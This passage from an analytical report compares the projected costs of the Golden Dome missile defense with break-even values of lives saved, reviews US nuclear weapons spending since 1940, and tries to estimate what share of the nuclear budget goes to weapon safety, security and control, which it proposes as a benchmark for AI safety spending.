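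| Layer | Size | Intended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 7,800 satellites, each with an interceptor | Up to 10 ICBMs launched almost together; hypersonic gliders |
| Upper surface | 3 sites with 60 long-range interceptors each | ICBMs |
| Lower surface | 4 sites with 48 naval-type interceptors each | ICBMs and hypersonic gliders |
| Regional | 35 sites with shorter-range interceptors | ICBMs, gliders and cruise missiles |

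The space layer would cost $743 billion, a little over 60 percent of the total. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate* quotes CBO's explanation. An interceptor has to be in low orbit to hit a missile during its few minutes of boost, but a satellite in low orbit can't stay above one place, so nearly all of the constellation is too far from the launch sites at any moment. In CBO's example, taking two shots at each of ten missiles requires 20 interceptors within reach at all times, and guaranteeing that takes thousands in orbit. Air drag also brings each satellite down after about five years, so the Pentagon would have to buy roughly 30,000 over 20 years, at an average of $22 million each. Cheaper rockets would hardly lower the layer's cost, because launches account for less than 5 percent of it.

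In a similar calculation, the physicists found that stopping ten of North Korea's older liquid-fueled ICBMs would take about 4,000 space interceptors. Stopping ten of its newer solid-fueled ICBMs, which burn out sooner, would take about 16,000. On those assumptions, CBO's 7,800 interceptors could stop only about five of the newer missiles.

CBO believes a $1.2 trillion missile defense system could fully engage an attack by a regional adversary such as North Korea, or a small attack by Russia or China. A full-scale attack by either Russia or China would overwhelm it, even with the nuclear forces they already have.

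The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion over ten years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, says the outside estimates are wrong because they don't describe what he is building. He says the analysts take the cost of "a legacy system, and they multiply it out" (Defense One, *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds*, 2026). David Mosher, who leads CBO's national security work, accepts part of this. He said he knew nothing about what the Pentagon was building because the program office had refused to meet his staff (Federal News Network, *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback*, 2026). He added that knowing more would not change the result, since CBO had estimated the cost of the president's order, not the Pentagon's plan.

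The space interceptors may account for most of the gap. CBO's total averages $60 billion a year and the Pentagon's averages $18.5 billion. Without the space layer, CBO's system would cost $448 billion, or $22.4 billion a year, which is not far from the Pentagon's figure. Guetlein told Congress in April 2026 that the Pentagon would not produce boost-phase space interceptors if it could not do so affordably. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, concludes that the administration is not building what the order described, and that $185 billion would buy an incremental improvement on today's defenses. CBO points out that the Pentagon may also be planning to pay for some interceptors from other accounts, in which case its $185 billion understates the cost.

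### What Congress has provided

Congress has approved only a small part of either sum. It provided $24.4 billion through reconciliation in 2025, and the regular defense bill for fiscal 2026 included about $13.4 billion more, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on Golden Dome Funds*. The appropriators who wrote that bill supported the program but complained that they lacked the budget information to assess it.

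For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $17.1 billion for Golden Dome through reconciliation and only $400 million in ordinary spending. The scaled-back reconciliation package that the Secretary of Defense presented in July left out the $17.1 billion. Colorado Politics' *General charged with Golden Dome raises alarm over future funding* (2026) quotes Guetlein warning in August that unless Congress found another way to pay, "there is no Golden Dome because there is no funding." The Senate committee's draft bill provides $9.4 billion in ordinary spending, about $8.1 billion less than the full request by MeriTalk's calculation.

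Shephard Media's *US seeks 32% boost for missile defence budget with $23 billion earmarked for interceptors* reports a much larger figure, a fiscal 2027 request of $52.8 billion for missile defense procurement and research of every kind. Much of that would buy Patriot and other interceptors, which the military also uses to defend bases and allies abroad. Using missile defense as a benchmark for other spending can give answers that differ by a factor of six, depending on which of these figures is chosen. Revealed valuation depends on what a government pays, and no Congress has agreed to spend the $1.2 trillion, so that figure is a poor guide to how much Americans value protection from missiles.

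### Nitze's criterion

The best-known test of whether a missile defense is worth building does not mention lives. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, set it out in a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985. As Michael Krepon recounts in *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010), Nitze said that a defense had to be feasible, able to survive an attack on itself, and "cost-effective at the margin". The last condition means that it must cost less to add enough defense to stop one more missile than it costs the attacker to add that missile:

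cost of stopping one more missile < cost of one more missile

If a defense fails this test, the attacker can restore the threat for less than the defender spent to reduce it. The attacker then builds more missiles, and both countries end up poorer and no safer. If the defense passes, the attacker has a reason to stop building missiles, because restoring the threat would cost more than the defense did.

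Stopping a missile from space would cost far more than the missile itself. The physicists estimate that the number of interceptors needed rises in proportion to the number of missiles an enemy launches at once, from 1,600 for one solid-fueled missile to 16,000 for ten. If CBO's constellation grows in the same way, each additional missile would require another 780 satellites. With replacements over 20 years, that comes to about 3,000 satellites and $66 billion. Even if an ICBM cost the attacker $1 billion, the defender would have to spend 66 times as much to counter it.

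Ground-based interceptors do better, at least in theory. The current ones cost about $70 million each, so four cost $280 million, which might be comparable to the price of an attacking missile. The next model will cost more than $500 million each. If the kill vehicles can't tell decoys from warheads, an attacker can add each extra target for the price of a balloon.

Officials who favored SDI disliked the criterion. *Memorandum From the Undersecretary of Defense for Policy (Ikle) to Secretary of Defense Weinberger* called such conditions "unjustifiably difficult" because they required the Pentagon to guarantee success in advance against countermeasures that Americans had only imagined. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner*, also from the SDI years, argued that new technology had overturned the old cost ratios. But forty years later,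 orbital mechanics still determines the cost ratio for space interceptors. A better objection to the criterion is that it ignores the wealth of the two sides. The United States can afford a bad cost ratio against North Korea, whose economy is tiny by comparison, but not against China.

Nitze's criterion and the break-even formula can give different results. The formula calculates the value of stopping a fixed attack, while Nitze assumed that the other side would respond to the defense. A defense that passes the break-even test against today's North Korean arsenal may fail it once North Korea has twice as many missiles.

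### The break-even case

CBO's system costs $60 billion a year. At $10 million per life, it has to prevent 6,000 expected deaths a year to be worth its price. If it guards against an attack that would kill 10 million people, it must therefore lower the yearly probability of that attack reaching its targets by

6,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0006

or 0.06 percentage points. The Transportation Department's $14.2 million per life brings this down to about 0.04 points, which makes little difference to what follows.

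Ten missiles could kill 10 million people only if each warhead killed a million. The American Physical Society says one warhead over a major city could kill that many, but this is twice the highest value per weapon used earlier. At the middle value of 270,000 deaths per weapon, ten warheads would kill 2.7 million people. The table below shows the annual probability of each attack at which a perfect defense would break even. A defense that worked half the time would need twice that probability.

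| Attack | Deaths | Break-even probability at $60 billion a year | Break-even probability at $18.5 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead on a city | 270,000 | 2.2% | 0.69% |
| Ten warheads, 270,000 deaths each | 2.7 million | 0.22% | 0.07% |
| Ten warheads, 1 million deaths each | 10 million | 0.06% | 0.02% |

None of the surveys described earlier asked about a ten-missile attack on the United States, but such an attack can't be more likely than the broader events that include it. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people anywhere in the world works out to 0.05 percent a year, below the 0.06 percent required. If they are right, even a defense that stopped every missile would not be worth $60 billion a year under these assumptions.

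The nuclear experts' figure for the same event is 0.24 percent. Small missile attacks on the United States would have to account for a quarter of that, which seems too much because the figure also covers wars between India and Pakistan and full exchanges with Russia or China. With Hellman's figure of 1 percent, they would have to account for only about one-seventeenth, which a reasonable person could believe.

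The case is harder to make with the lower death toll, because it then requires a yearly probability of 0.22 percent, more than half the middle estimate for a nuclear attack of any kind, anywhere. Even Lugar's 2.2 percent gives less support than it seems to, since most of his respondents expected the attack to come from terrorists, who are unlikely to own an ICBM.

The cheaper system looks better if it would stop the same attacks, as the right-hand column assumes, but Harrison doubts that it would. The $9.4 billion in the Senate bill would need to prevent only 940 expected deaths a year to justify its cost. For the attack that would kill 2.7 million people, that means lowering the yearly chance of it succeeding by about 0.03 percentage points, which is plausible if the money bought a shield that worked.

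In CBO's breakdown, the space layer costs $37 billion a year and the rest of the system $22.4 billion. If the ground layers alone would stop eight out of ten warheads in the attack that kills 10 million, they would break even at a yearly attack probability of about 0.03 percent. The space layer could save only the remaining 2 million people, so it would need a probability of about 0.19 percent to break even, about six times higher. The argument for space interceptors is strongest if decoys defeat the ground layers completely, because space interceptors strike in the boost phase, before the missile releases any decoys. In that case, the ground interceptors would save nobody and the space layer would break even at about 0.04 percent.

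Besides killing people, an attack on even one city could wreck the economy and change the country's politics for decades. Spending $60 billion a year to defend against an attack with a yearly probability of 0.1 percent would be justified only if the total harm were at least $60 trillion, nearly two years of US output. The deaths from one warhead, valued at $10 million each, account for $2.7 trillion of that.

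### Deterrence, bargaining and accidents

The table leaves out some of the arguments that supporters make for missile defense. In an essay for a Heritage Foundation reader, Pfaltzgraff (2008) called the missile defense budget, then just over $8 billion, modest compared with the consequences of losing a single city. The comparison has some force, but it doesn't account for probability. If losing the city meant 270,000 deaths, spending $8 billion a year would be worthwhile only if it cut the yearly risk of that loss by at least 0.3 percentage points.

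Accidents are another reason for missile defense. The law that set US policy in 1999 called for a limited defense, which officials took to include defense against an accidental or unauthorized launch of one or a few Russian or Chinese missiles. A small system might be enough, because nobody would have planned such a launch to overwhelm it. But the missiles would still carry any decoys their owner had fitted, and the $60 billion a year in the first row of the table would be very hard to justify for protection against single warheads.

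Missile defense could also deter limited, deliberate attacks. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* gives coercive or limited nuclear attacks as a reason to build Golden Dome. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Defending America*, notes that earlier administrations declined to build defenses against coercive strikes by Russia or China because they did not regard either as a significant nuclear threat to the United States. In a crisis, Russia might fire two or three missiles to frighten Washington into backing down. If the United States could stop that many, Russia would have to fire many more to be sure of hitting anything, and an attack that large would invite full retaliation. The defense would therefore deter the small attack without being used. Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Golden Dome is also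 partly for stopping long-range conventional weapons, which an enemy might use believing they would not bring a nuclear response.

Some evidence also suggests that missile defense can be useful in negotiations. Krepon credits Nitze with using SDI to secure deep cuts in nuclear weapons, and quotes Reagan's national security adviser as calling this "the greatest sting operation in history." But Soviet negotiators insisted at the time that SDI would force them to build more missiles, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Nitze's approach also depended on holding back any defense that could not meet his conditions, so it offers little support for building one regardless of cost.

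The physicists explicitly left deterrence and bargaining out of their study. They also wrote that a defense gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, since even one warhead getting through would be catastrophic. That standard is too strict for a calculation of lives saved, because stopping nine warheads out of ten would save most of the people at risk. But the physicists are right that an adversary may respond long before a defense works well. They note that China may be building several hundred new missile silos, possibly so that enough of its missiles would survive an American first strike and get past the interceptors. CBO calls the strategic consequences of its system unclear and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, is concerned that the system might encourage large attacks even if it deterred small ones.

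These effects could easily outweigh everything in the table. CBO's system could not stop a full attack on the United States, which would kill about 115 million people on the middle estimate, but it might change the chance of one. If the system lowered that chance by 0.005 percentage points a year, or about 1 in 19,000, through deterrence or a better arms treaty, it would prevent 6,000 expected deaths and justify its cost even if it never intercepted a missile. If it raised the chance by the same amount, that would cancel the benefit of a system that otherwise just broke even. The surveys of nuclear risk are far too imprecise to detect a change that small.

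## What the United States has spent on nuclear weapons

The United States has relied mainly on deterrence to protect itself against nuclear attack, which means threatening retaliation that an attacker would find unacceptable. The weapons for that retaliation have cost far more than missile defense. Their total cost is an obvious benchmark for spending on other catastrophes, but nobody knew it for more than fifty years.

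### The first full count

The first full estimate came from a four-year project at the Brookings Institution that led to the book *Atomic Audit* (Schwartz 1998). Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* (1998) puts the total for those years at no less than $5.48 trillion in 1996 dollars.

The government had never kept a count of its spending on nuclear weapons, so the project's team built one from budget records. Stephen Schwartz, who directed the project, described these sources in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (1998). The most useful was a Pentagon database, started in 1962, that tracks the yearly cost of every major defense program. The Pentagon declassified it for the project, and the team used it to find the costs of about 700 programs related to nuclear weapons. Other records were patchy or missing. The official in charge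 of the Energy Department's historical budget data told the team that its figures were more reliable than his, because the department had no record of how it had derived many of its own.

The team counted the cost of researching, testing and producing the weapons; the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carry them; the networks that control them; defenses against other countries' weapons; nuclear waste; secrecy; and compensation for people the program harmed. About $1.2 trillion of the total is an estimate that assumes 15 percent of the cost of general-purpose forces went to their nuclear missions. Schwartz thinks the true share was higher.

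The $5.48 trillion is 29 percent of all US military spending in those years and almost 11 percent of all federal spending. Only Social Security and non-nuclear defense cost more. In a later issue brief, Schwartz breaks down a total of $5.8 trillion, which includes another $340 billion that the country would still have to pay after 1996 for waste disposal, cleanup and dismantling.

| Category | Cost in 1996 dollars | Share |
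|---|---|---|
| Developing, testing and building warheads | $409 billion | 7% |
| Deploying them on aircraft, missiles, submarines and other systems | $3.2 trillion | 56% |
| Command, control, communications and intelligence | $831 billion | 14% |
| Defenses against nuclear attack | $937 billion | 16% |
| Waste, cleanup, dismantling and other costs | about $400 billion | 7% |

Deploying the warheads cost about eight times as much as building them. The fourth row covers air defense, missile defense, antisubmarine warfare and civil defense, so adding the earlier missile defense totals to the $5.8 trillion would count much of that money twice.

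The $5.48 trillion is roughly $11 trillion in current dollars, or an average of about $200 billion a year from 1940 to 1996, since US consumer prices have slightly more than doubled since 1996. A broader price index gives a somewhat lower figure. *Following the Money* (Schwartz 2025) puts the cumulative cost at more than $12 trillion, adjusted for inflation. The two totals are consistent if Schwartz's includes spending after 1996.

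### Plans for 2025 to 2034

The arsenal is much smaller now, but nearly all of it needs refurbishing or replacing over the next two decades. The law requires CBO to project the cost every two years. Its latest projection, CBO (2025), puts the total at $946 billion for 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year, without adjusting for inflation.

| Purpose | Cost, 2025–2034 |
|---|---|
| Operating and sustaining current and future forces | $357 billion |
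| Modernizing delivery systems and their weapons | $309 billion |
| Modernizing command, control, communications and early warning | $79 billion |
| Modernizing the laboratories and factories | $72 billion |
| Likely cost growth, judging by past programs | $129 billion |

The Energy Department, which builds the warheads, accounts for 30 percent of the planned spending before cost growth. *Atomic Audit* puts the share for warheads at 7 percent, but the two shares measure different things. For example, CBO omits missile defense, which makes its total smaller, and the department's share includes submarine reactors.

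CBO's ten-year cost projections have risen quickly. CBO projected costs of $400 billion for 2017 to 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CBO Study Presents Options For A More Affordable Nuclear Modernization Plan* (2017). Its projection rose to $756 billion in 2023 and $946 billion in 2025. Of that last $190 billion increase, $93 billion comes from higher planned spending in the eight years that both projections cover. Another $65 billion comes from moving the ten-year period forward, which replaces two cheaper years with two more expensive ones. The rest comes from a larger allowance for cost growth.

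Figures for a single year also depend on what is counted. For 2025, CBO counts $66 billion. Schwartz gives $53 billion a year for core programs and nearly $80 billion with cleanup, missile defense, nonproliferation and related intelligence. CBO includes some intelligence and warning systems but excludes the rest of what Schwartz adds. It also excludes a share of general military overhead.

The projection also omits much of the overrun on Sentinel, the new land-based ICBM. In 2020 the Pentagon expected the program to cost $78 billion. A mandatory review in July 2024 raised this to $141 billion in the same 2020 dollars, mostly because of the silos, the launch centers and the changeover from the old missile. CBO worked from budget documents that put the cost at $106 billion, so its projection excludes the last $34 billion or so, some of which may fall outside the ten years. It also excludes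 improvements that would keep the current missile, Minuteman III, in service longer. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul* quotes government auditors who think the Air Force may need Minuteman III through 2050, 14 years longer than planned.

Nobody has published a newer cost for Sentinel. The restructured program will use all new silos, according to Defense Daily's *Town Halls for USAF LGM-35A Sentinel to Restart This Month*. General Dale White, who oversees the program, said in the spring of 2026 that a new estimate would be ready by summer. In September he told journalists that he didn't think the Pentagon was "anywhere near a number right now", although he expected the result to be within the range already discussed (Military Times, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*, 2026).

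CBO's next projection is due in 2027. Until then, the best indication of the trend is the administration's budget request. Liang (2026), in *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*, reports that the Pentagon requested $71.4 billion for nuclear weapons for fiscal 2027, 15 percent more than the year before. That figure excludes the Energy Department's spending. The Navy's estimate for building its 12 new missile submarines has risen from $126.4 billion to $146.4 billion in two years. The $946 billion projection is therefore more likely too low than too high, unless Congress cancels something large.

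### How the arsenal reached its size

The United States had a handful of nuclear weapons in 1945 and 31,255 in 1967, according to Schwartz's *Unaccountable*. Several senior officials thought far fewer would be enough.

| Year | Official | Estimate of what was enough | What the country had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Admiral Arleigh Burke, chief of naval operations | 720 warheads on submarines | About six times as many |
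| 1960 | General Maxwell Taylor, former Army chief of staff | A few hundred missiles and a few bombers | About 7,000 strategic warheads |
| 1964 | Robert McNamara, secretary of defense | 400 equivalent megatons | 17,000 equivalent megatons |

Equivalent megatons measure explosive power, adjusted for the different blast effects of large and small warheads. Burke and Taylor had a stake in the matter, since the Navy wanted money for submarines and the Army wanted the Air Force to have less. But McNamara was responsible for all the services, and his estimate was less than a fortieth of the arsenal he ran.

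Rivalry between the services accounts for part of the difference. In the 1950s the Air Force was taking a growing share of the military budget, and the Army proposed its own nuclear weapons to get some of the money. It seriously considered how to use them only after deploying them. Army war games in the winter of 1952–53 suggested that a nuclear war would require more soldiers, because a single weapon could kill or injure thousands and the Army would need large reserves. General James Gavin, who described this result, later asked Congress for 151,000 warheads for the Army alone, more than twice the roughly 70,000 that the country built for all the services during the Cold War.

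The Air Force and the Navy competed in the same way. When the Navy introduced missile submarines, the Air Force commissioned studies arguing against them and proposed new bombers to win the mission back. This competition produced the triad of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, whose weapons the Pentagon is now replacing. Strategists argue that each part of the triad makes up for the weaknesses of the others, but James Schlesinger, defense secretary in the 1970s, called this "just a rationalization".

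The military services also had little reason to economize on warheads, because the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made them, paid for them from its own budget. A service had to pay for the missile or aircraft but not for the warhead it carried. Former officials have said that the stockpile would have been significantly smaller if the military had paid for the warheads it requested.

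Target lists then grew along with the arsenal. As early as the 1960s, according to Schwartz, planners were finding targets for the weapons they had rather than requesting weapons for the targets they needed to destroy. From 1961 until the late 1980s there were always more targets than weapons, even while the stockpile was growing, so the lists always appeared to justify a larger force. Secrecy hid a great deal of duplication, and planners sometimes aimed dozens of warheads at an installation that one could have destroyed.

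A misreading in 1974 added to the demand for weapons. Schlesinger wanted US forces to be able to destroy 70 percent of the Soviet industry needed for economic recovery, but his staff took this to mean 70 percent of every factory. If a country has 100 equally important factories, the first goal requires destroying 70, while the second requires attacking all 100. Nobody noticed the error for years, and Schwartz estimates that it created a requirement for perhaps several thousand extra weapons.

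Some of the growth was a reaction to real danger and poor information. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the Korean War began the next year, and the United States had no reliable way to count Soviet forces. Because the Air Force was building thousands of long-range bombers, its intelligence officers assumed the Soviets would too, but the Soviet Union never built a large bomber force. Planning for the worst was understandable in 1950, but the Pentagon kept the larger arsenal long after it had better intelligence.

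### The missing total

Several people in government tried to find out what the weapons cost. When the Atomic Energy Commission prepared its first budget in 1947, its chairman found that the Army had left no books showing what the wartime program cost. In 1950 the staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy calculated that only three cents of each military dollar went to atomic bombs, but they had counted only the commission's budget. The military was also spending a quarter to a third of its own budget on nuclear forces, so the true share was roughly ten times higher.

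The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, believed the country was spending too little on atomic weapons. In September 1951 he called for all-out production, and the next day he let the commission brief him for the first time on the size of the stockpile. Air Force officials tried to add up their own nuclear costs to show that he was wrong about the spending. They eventually gave up, finding the task "inherently impossible" because so many programs overlapped.

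McNamara improved the accounts in 1961 when he grouped the defense budget by purpose. His category for strategic forces came closest to a nuclear budget, but it left out battlefield nuclear weapons, most research on delivery systems, and most of the central command and communications network. In May 1962 President Kennedy asked for a procedure to report the combined cost of warheads and delivery systems, but officials never produced one. In the 1990s the Pentagon published charts that treated the strategic category as the whole nuclear budget. Schwartz calculates that the true costs were at least three times higher.

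### Was the spending a considered choice?

Spending shows how much a government valued something only if the government compared what it was buying with the price. During the Cold War nobody knew the price of the whole arsenal, and the military services that requested warheads did not pay for them. Buyers who get something free may keep asking for more until another one has almost no value to them. The cost of the last few thousand warheads is therefore weak evidence of how much protection anyone thought they added.

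Break-even arithmetic doesn't solve this problem. At $10 million per life, spending $95 billion a year has to prevent 9,500 expected deaths a year to break even. If a full attack would kill 115 million Americans, the middle estimate used earlier, the arsenal must lower the yearly probability of one by about 1 in 12,100. Many people would believe that deterrence does at least that much, although whether the arsenal has prevented a war is disputed. But if a force costing a tenth as much would deter an attack equally well, it would break even by lowering the probability by only 1 in 121,000, and the other 90 percent of the money would add no deterrence. The full budget would still pass the test, because the test averages the benefit over all the spending.

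The main counterargument is that Congress voted for the money. It votes every year, program by program, and it can refuse. Congress cut the fiscal 2025 request for Sentinel from $3.7 billion to $3.2 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Administration Increases Nuclear Weapons Budget*. Decades of votes on submarines, bombers and missiles could show that Congress thought each was worth at least its cost, even if no member ever saw the total.

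Congress often had little basis for judging how much safety each program added, which weakens this argument. Members approved weapons to meet requirements that came from inflated target lists, and the Atomic Energy Commission's early budgets gave them almost no detail. The programs also brought jobs to members' districts. By Schwartz's count, Congress has cancelled only two nuclear weapons programs in nearly 80 years: the Safeguard missile defense in 1975 and a replacement warhead in 2008. As of 1998, it had never held a hearing or a vote on the cost and scale of the nuclear program as a whole. The votes are good evidence that Congress wanted a nuclear deterrent and would pay a lot for one, but much weaker evidence that it wanted one of this size.

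Jack Mendelsohn defends the spending in *Nuclear Reckoning* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), a review of *Atomic Audit*. He argues that countering the Soviet Union with conventional forces alone would have cost the United States and its allies considerably more. If so, the arsenal was the cheaper way to reach a goal they had already accepted, and that goal must have been worth at least the arsenal's cost to them. Schwartz replies that the savings never appeared, because the country also built a large conventional force and spent two and a half times as much on it as on nuclear weapons. But Mendelsohn's comparison is with an even larger conventional force that was never built, so actual spending can't show whether he is right. Even if he is, his argument supports having nuclear weapons but doesn't justify having 31,000 of them.

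The lack of a total matters less for today's arsenal, because CBO has published ten-year cost projections since 2013, at the request of Congress, and members can see roughly what they are committing to. That makes the current $95 billion a year a better benchmark than the $5.48 trillion, though still an imperfect one. The projected cost has more than doubled since 2017, and Congress has kept funding the plans. Mendelsohn doubted in 1999 that an annual total would lead to better decisions, because he thought politicians tend to overlook inconvenient facts. The votes since 2013 are consistent with his view, but also with members having weighed the cost and decided that deterrence was worth it.

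## The share of nuclear spending that goes to preventing accidents and unauthorized use

Part of the nuclear budget pays to prevent accidental explosions and unauthorized use of the weapons. This part may be a closer parallel to AI safety spending than the cost of the whole arsenal, because the institution that creates the danger also pays to contain it, as an AI developer does. If the share of nuclear spending that goes to safety were known, it could be a benchmark for developers of other hazardous technologies.

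US officials distinguish safety from security and control. Safety measures prevent accidental nuclear explosions and releases of radioactive material, security measures keep unauthorized people away from the weapons, and control measures prevent unauthorized use. These definitions come from the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel of three physicists chaired by Sidney Drell.

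### How the safeguards work

A typical warhead has a plutonium core inside a shell of ordinary high explosive. To start a nuclear explosion, the shell must detonate evenly, squeezing the core from every side. A bullet or a fall would set it off at a single point. A weapon is one-point safe if such a detonation has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT. The Pentagon set this limit in 1968 and required designers to meet it without relying on an added safety device. It also required that the chance of faulty components setting off a weapon be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident.

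A one-point-safe weapon can still scatter plutonium if its explosive goes off. The panel estimated that one such accident could contaminate about 100 square kilometers and cost at least half a billion dollars to clean up. Insensitive high explosive makes this much less likely, because it needs an impact at about 1,200 miles an hour to detonate, compared with about 100 for conventional explosive. But insensitive explosive has only two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it must be heavier or less powerful.

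Strong links and weak links protect the firing circuit. A strong link is a switch that blocks electric power until it receives a particular signal. Modern weapons have two, one that closes on a coded input from the operator and one that closes only when it senses the motion of a real flight. The panel thought each would fail in an accident less than once in a thousand times. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than

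1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

An intense fire might defeat both switches at once, so designers add a weak link. This is a part the weapon needs to detonate, such as a capacitor, that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links. The fire then disables the weapon before it can bypass the switches.

In addition to strong links, which guard against stray electricity, some weapons have coded locks, called permissive action links, to prevent unauthorized use. The lock keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters a secret code, which the crew receives only with an authorized order. Later versions also shut down after several wrong guesses. In 1990 the panel was satisfied with the locks on Air Force missiles and bombs, but noted that a submarine crew could physically launch its missiles without an outside code. The Navy added a coded device later that decade.

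Other controls depend on people. Under the two-person rule, no one may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each member of the pair must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch center, two officers must turn keys at the same time, at stations too far apart for one person to reach both. The military also screens everyone who works with the weapons for medical, psychological and disciplinary problems, and commanders can suspend anyone who develops such a problem.

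### The accidents and false alarms

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons engineer concluded in a 1969 memo that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Eric Schlosser, who wrote *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear accidents, obtained the memo. In 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, and the conventional explosive in two of its four bombs went off on the ground. In 1968 a B-52 with four bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. The Palomares and Thule accidents both scattered plutonium.

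Schlosser's main subject is an accident at Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980. A technician dropped a heavy socket down the silo of a Titan II missile, where it punctured a fuel tank. Hours later the missile exploded, killing one airman and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo without detonating it.

| Event | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional visit to US nuclear bases in Europe, 1960 | President Kennedy ordered coded locks for weapons there, 1962 | 2 years |
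| Goldsboro, 1961 | Numerical safety limits, 1968 | 7 years |
| Goldsboro, 1961 | First bomb with modern strong and weak links, 1977 | 16 years |
| Thule, 1968 | Bombers stopped flying with nuclear weapons on airborne alert, 1968 | Under a year |
| Palomares, 1966, and Thule, 1968 | First weapons with insensitive explosive, 1979 | 13 and 11 years |
| Damascus, 1980 | Last Titan II retired, 1987 | 7 years |

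An accident did not necessarily cause the change that followed it. The Titan II was old and due for replacement anyway, and the coded locks came from worries about who could get at weapons on allied bases. Changes in operating practice generally came faster than changes in hardware.

In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning computers and produced a false warning of a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false reports of incoming missiles on two days. Each time, officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no attack. The Air Force then built a separate facility for exercises and tests and improved the error checks on warning messages.

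Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) argues that added safeguards can create new dangers. The bomber that crashed at Thule was circling to monitor an early-warning radar, so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact with the radar meant an attack or a technical fault. If the crash had destroyed the radar or set off a bomb, commanders might have mistaken it for the start of a Soviet attack.

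People who looked at this history in 1990 drew different conclusions. Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* called the nuclear safety record perfect because no accident had produced a nuclear explosion. The House Armed Services Committee's panel praised the same record but warned against becoming complacent because of success and luck. The panel had new three-dimensional simulations showing that some warheads were more likely to explode by accident than designers had believed.

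The accident record alone can't show how safe the weapons were. The Pentagon's official list has 32 serious accidents from 1950 to 1980. Even if each had carried a 5 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, which is 50,000 times the limit set in 1968, there would have been a 19 percent chance that none of them caused one.

### Looking for safety in the budget

Nobody seems to have added up what the United States spends on nuclear weapon safety. *Atomic Audit* has totals for building, deploying, controlling and dismantling the weapons, but Brookings' list of its contents shows none for safety. The summary tables in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* have no line for it either. They do list three related programs, for which Congress provided about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2025: $1,084 million to guard the laboratories and factories, $354 million to transport weapons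 and materials securely, and $75 million to prevent sabotage of weapon designs and parts.

Other safety spending falls under budget lines that also pay for other work. The department pays for nuclear explosive safety and use control from a line called Multi-Weapon Systems, which received $527 million in 2025 and also covers maintenance and digital engineering. The budget for each new warhead includes its safer components. CBO's breakdown of nuclear costs has no separate line for the Pentagon's guards, paired crews or personnel screening.

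Command and control is the largest item that might count as safety spending. CBO projects $79 billion for modernizing these systems and early warning, about 8 percent of the $946 billion ten-year total. Including operating costs brings the figure to $154 billion, half of it for early warning, or 19 percent of planned spending before CBO's allowance for cost growth.

These systems help leaders both to use nuclear weapons and to refrain from using them. CBO lists their functions as communicating with the forces, issuing commands, detecting attacks and ruling out false alarms. The satellites used to identify the 1979 alarm as false would also let a president launch missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them. That option makes false alarms so dangerous, because a president who planned to wait for the first explosions would have much less reason to act on one. The same spending therefore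 supports both firing and restraint, and there is no agreed way to divide it between them.

The table compares several assumptions with the $65.9 billion that CBO counts for nuclear forces in 2025.

| What counts as safety, security or control | Cost in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Energy Department's three security programs only | $1.5 billion | 2% |
| Those programs and half of command, control and early warning | $8.6 billion | 13% |
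| Those programs, all of Multi-Weapon Systems, and all of command, control and early warning | $16.1 billion | 24% |
| All of the above and a tenth of everything else | $21.1 billion | 32% |

The 2 percent is a reasonable lower bound because it assumes that the Pentagon spends nothing on keeping its weapons safe, which is false, although some of the transport money it counts would be necessary even if safety were no concern. The 32 percent is an upper bound only if a tenth is a generous allowance for the Pentagon's guards, crews and screening and for safer warhead designs. No published figure supports that share. The estimate also leaves out the Energy Department's teams for nuclear terrorism and emergencies, which received $503 million in 2024 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*. Including them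 would add less than one percentage point.

This spending looks better in a break-even calculation than most of the programs considered so far. At $10 million per life, the three security programs, which cost $1.5 billion a year, have to prevent 150 expected deaths a year. If one nuclear explosion in a city would kill 270,000 people, they break even by lowering its yearly probability by 1 in 1,800. Command, control and early warning cost $14.1 billion in 2025, so they would have to lower the yearly probability of a full attack on the United States, with 115 million deaths, by about 1 in 82,000. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate for a US or Russian launch on a false alarm was 0.9 percent a year. If that is roughly right, and such a launch would lead to a full attack, the systems need to reduce the risk by only about one part in 700. But early warning also makes it possible to launch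 on a false alarm, so it is uncertain whether it lowers or raises the risk overall.

### Safety spending as a fraction of program cost

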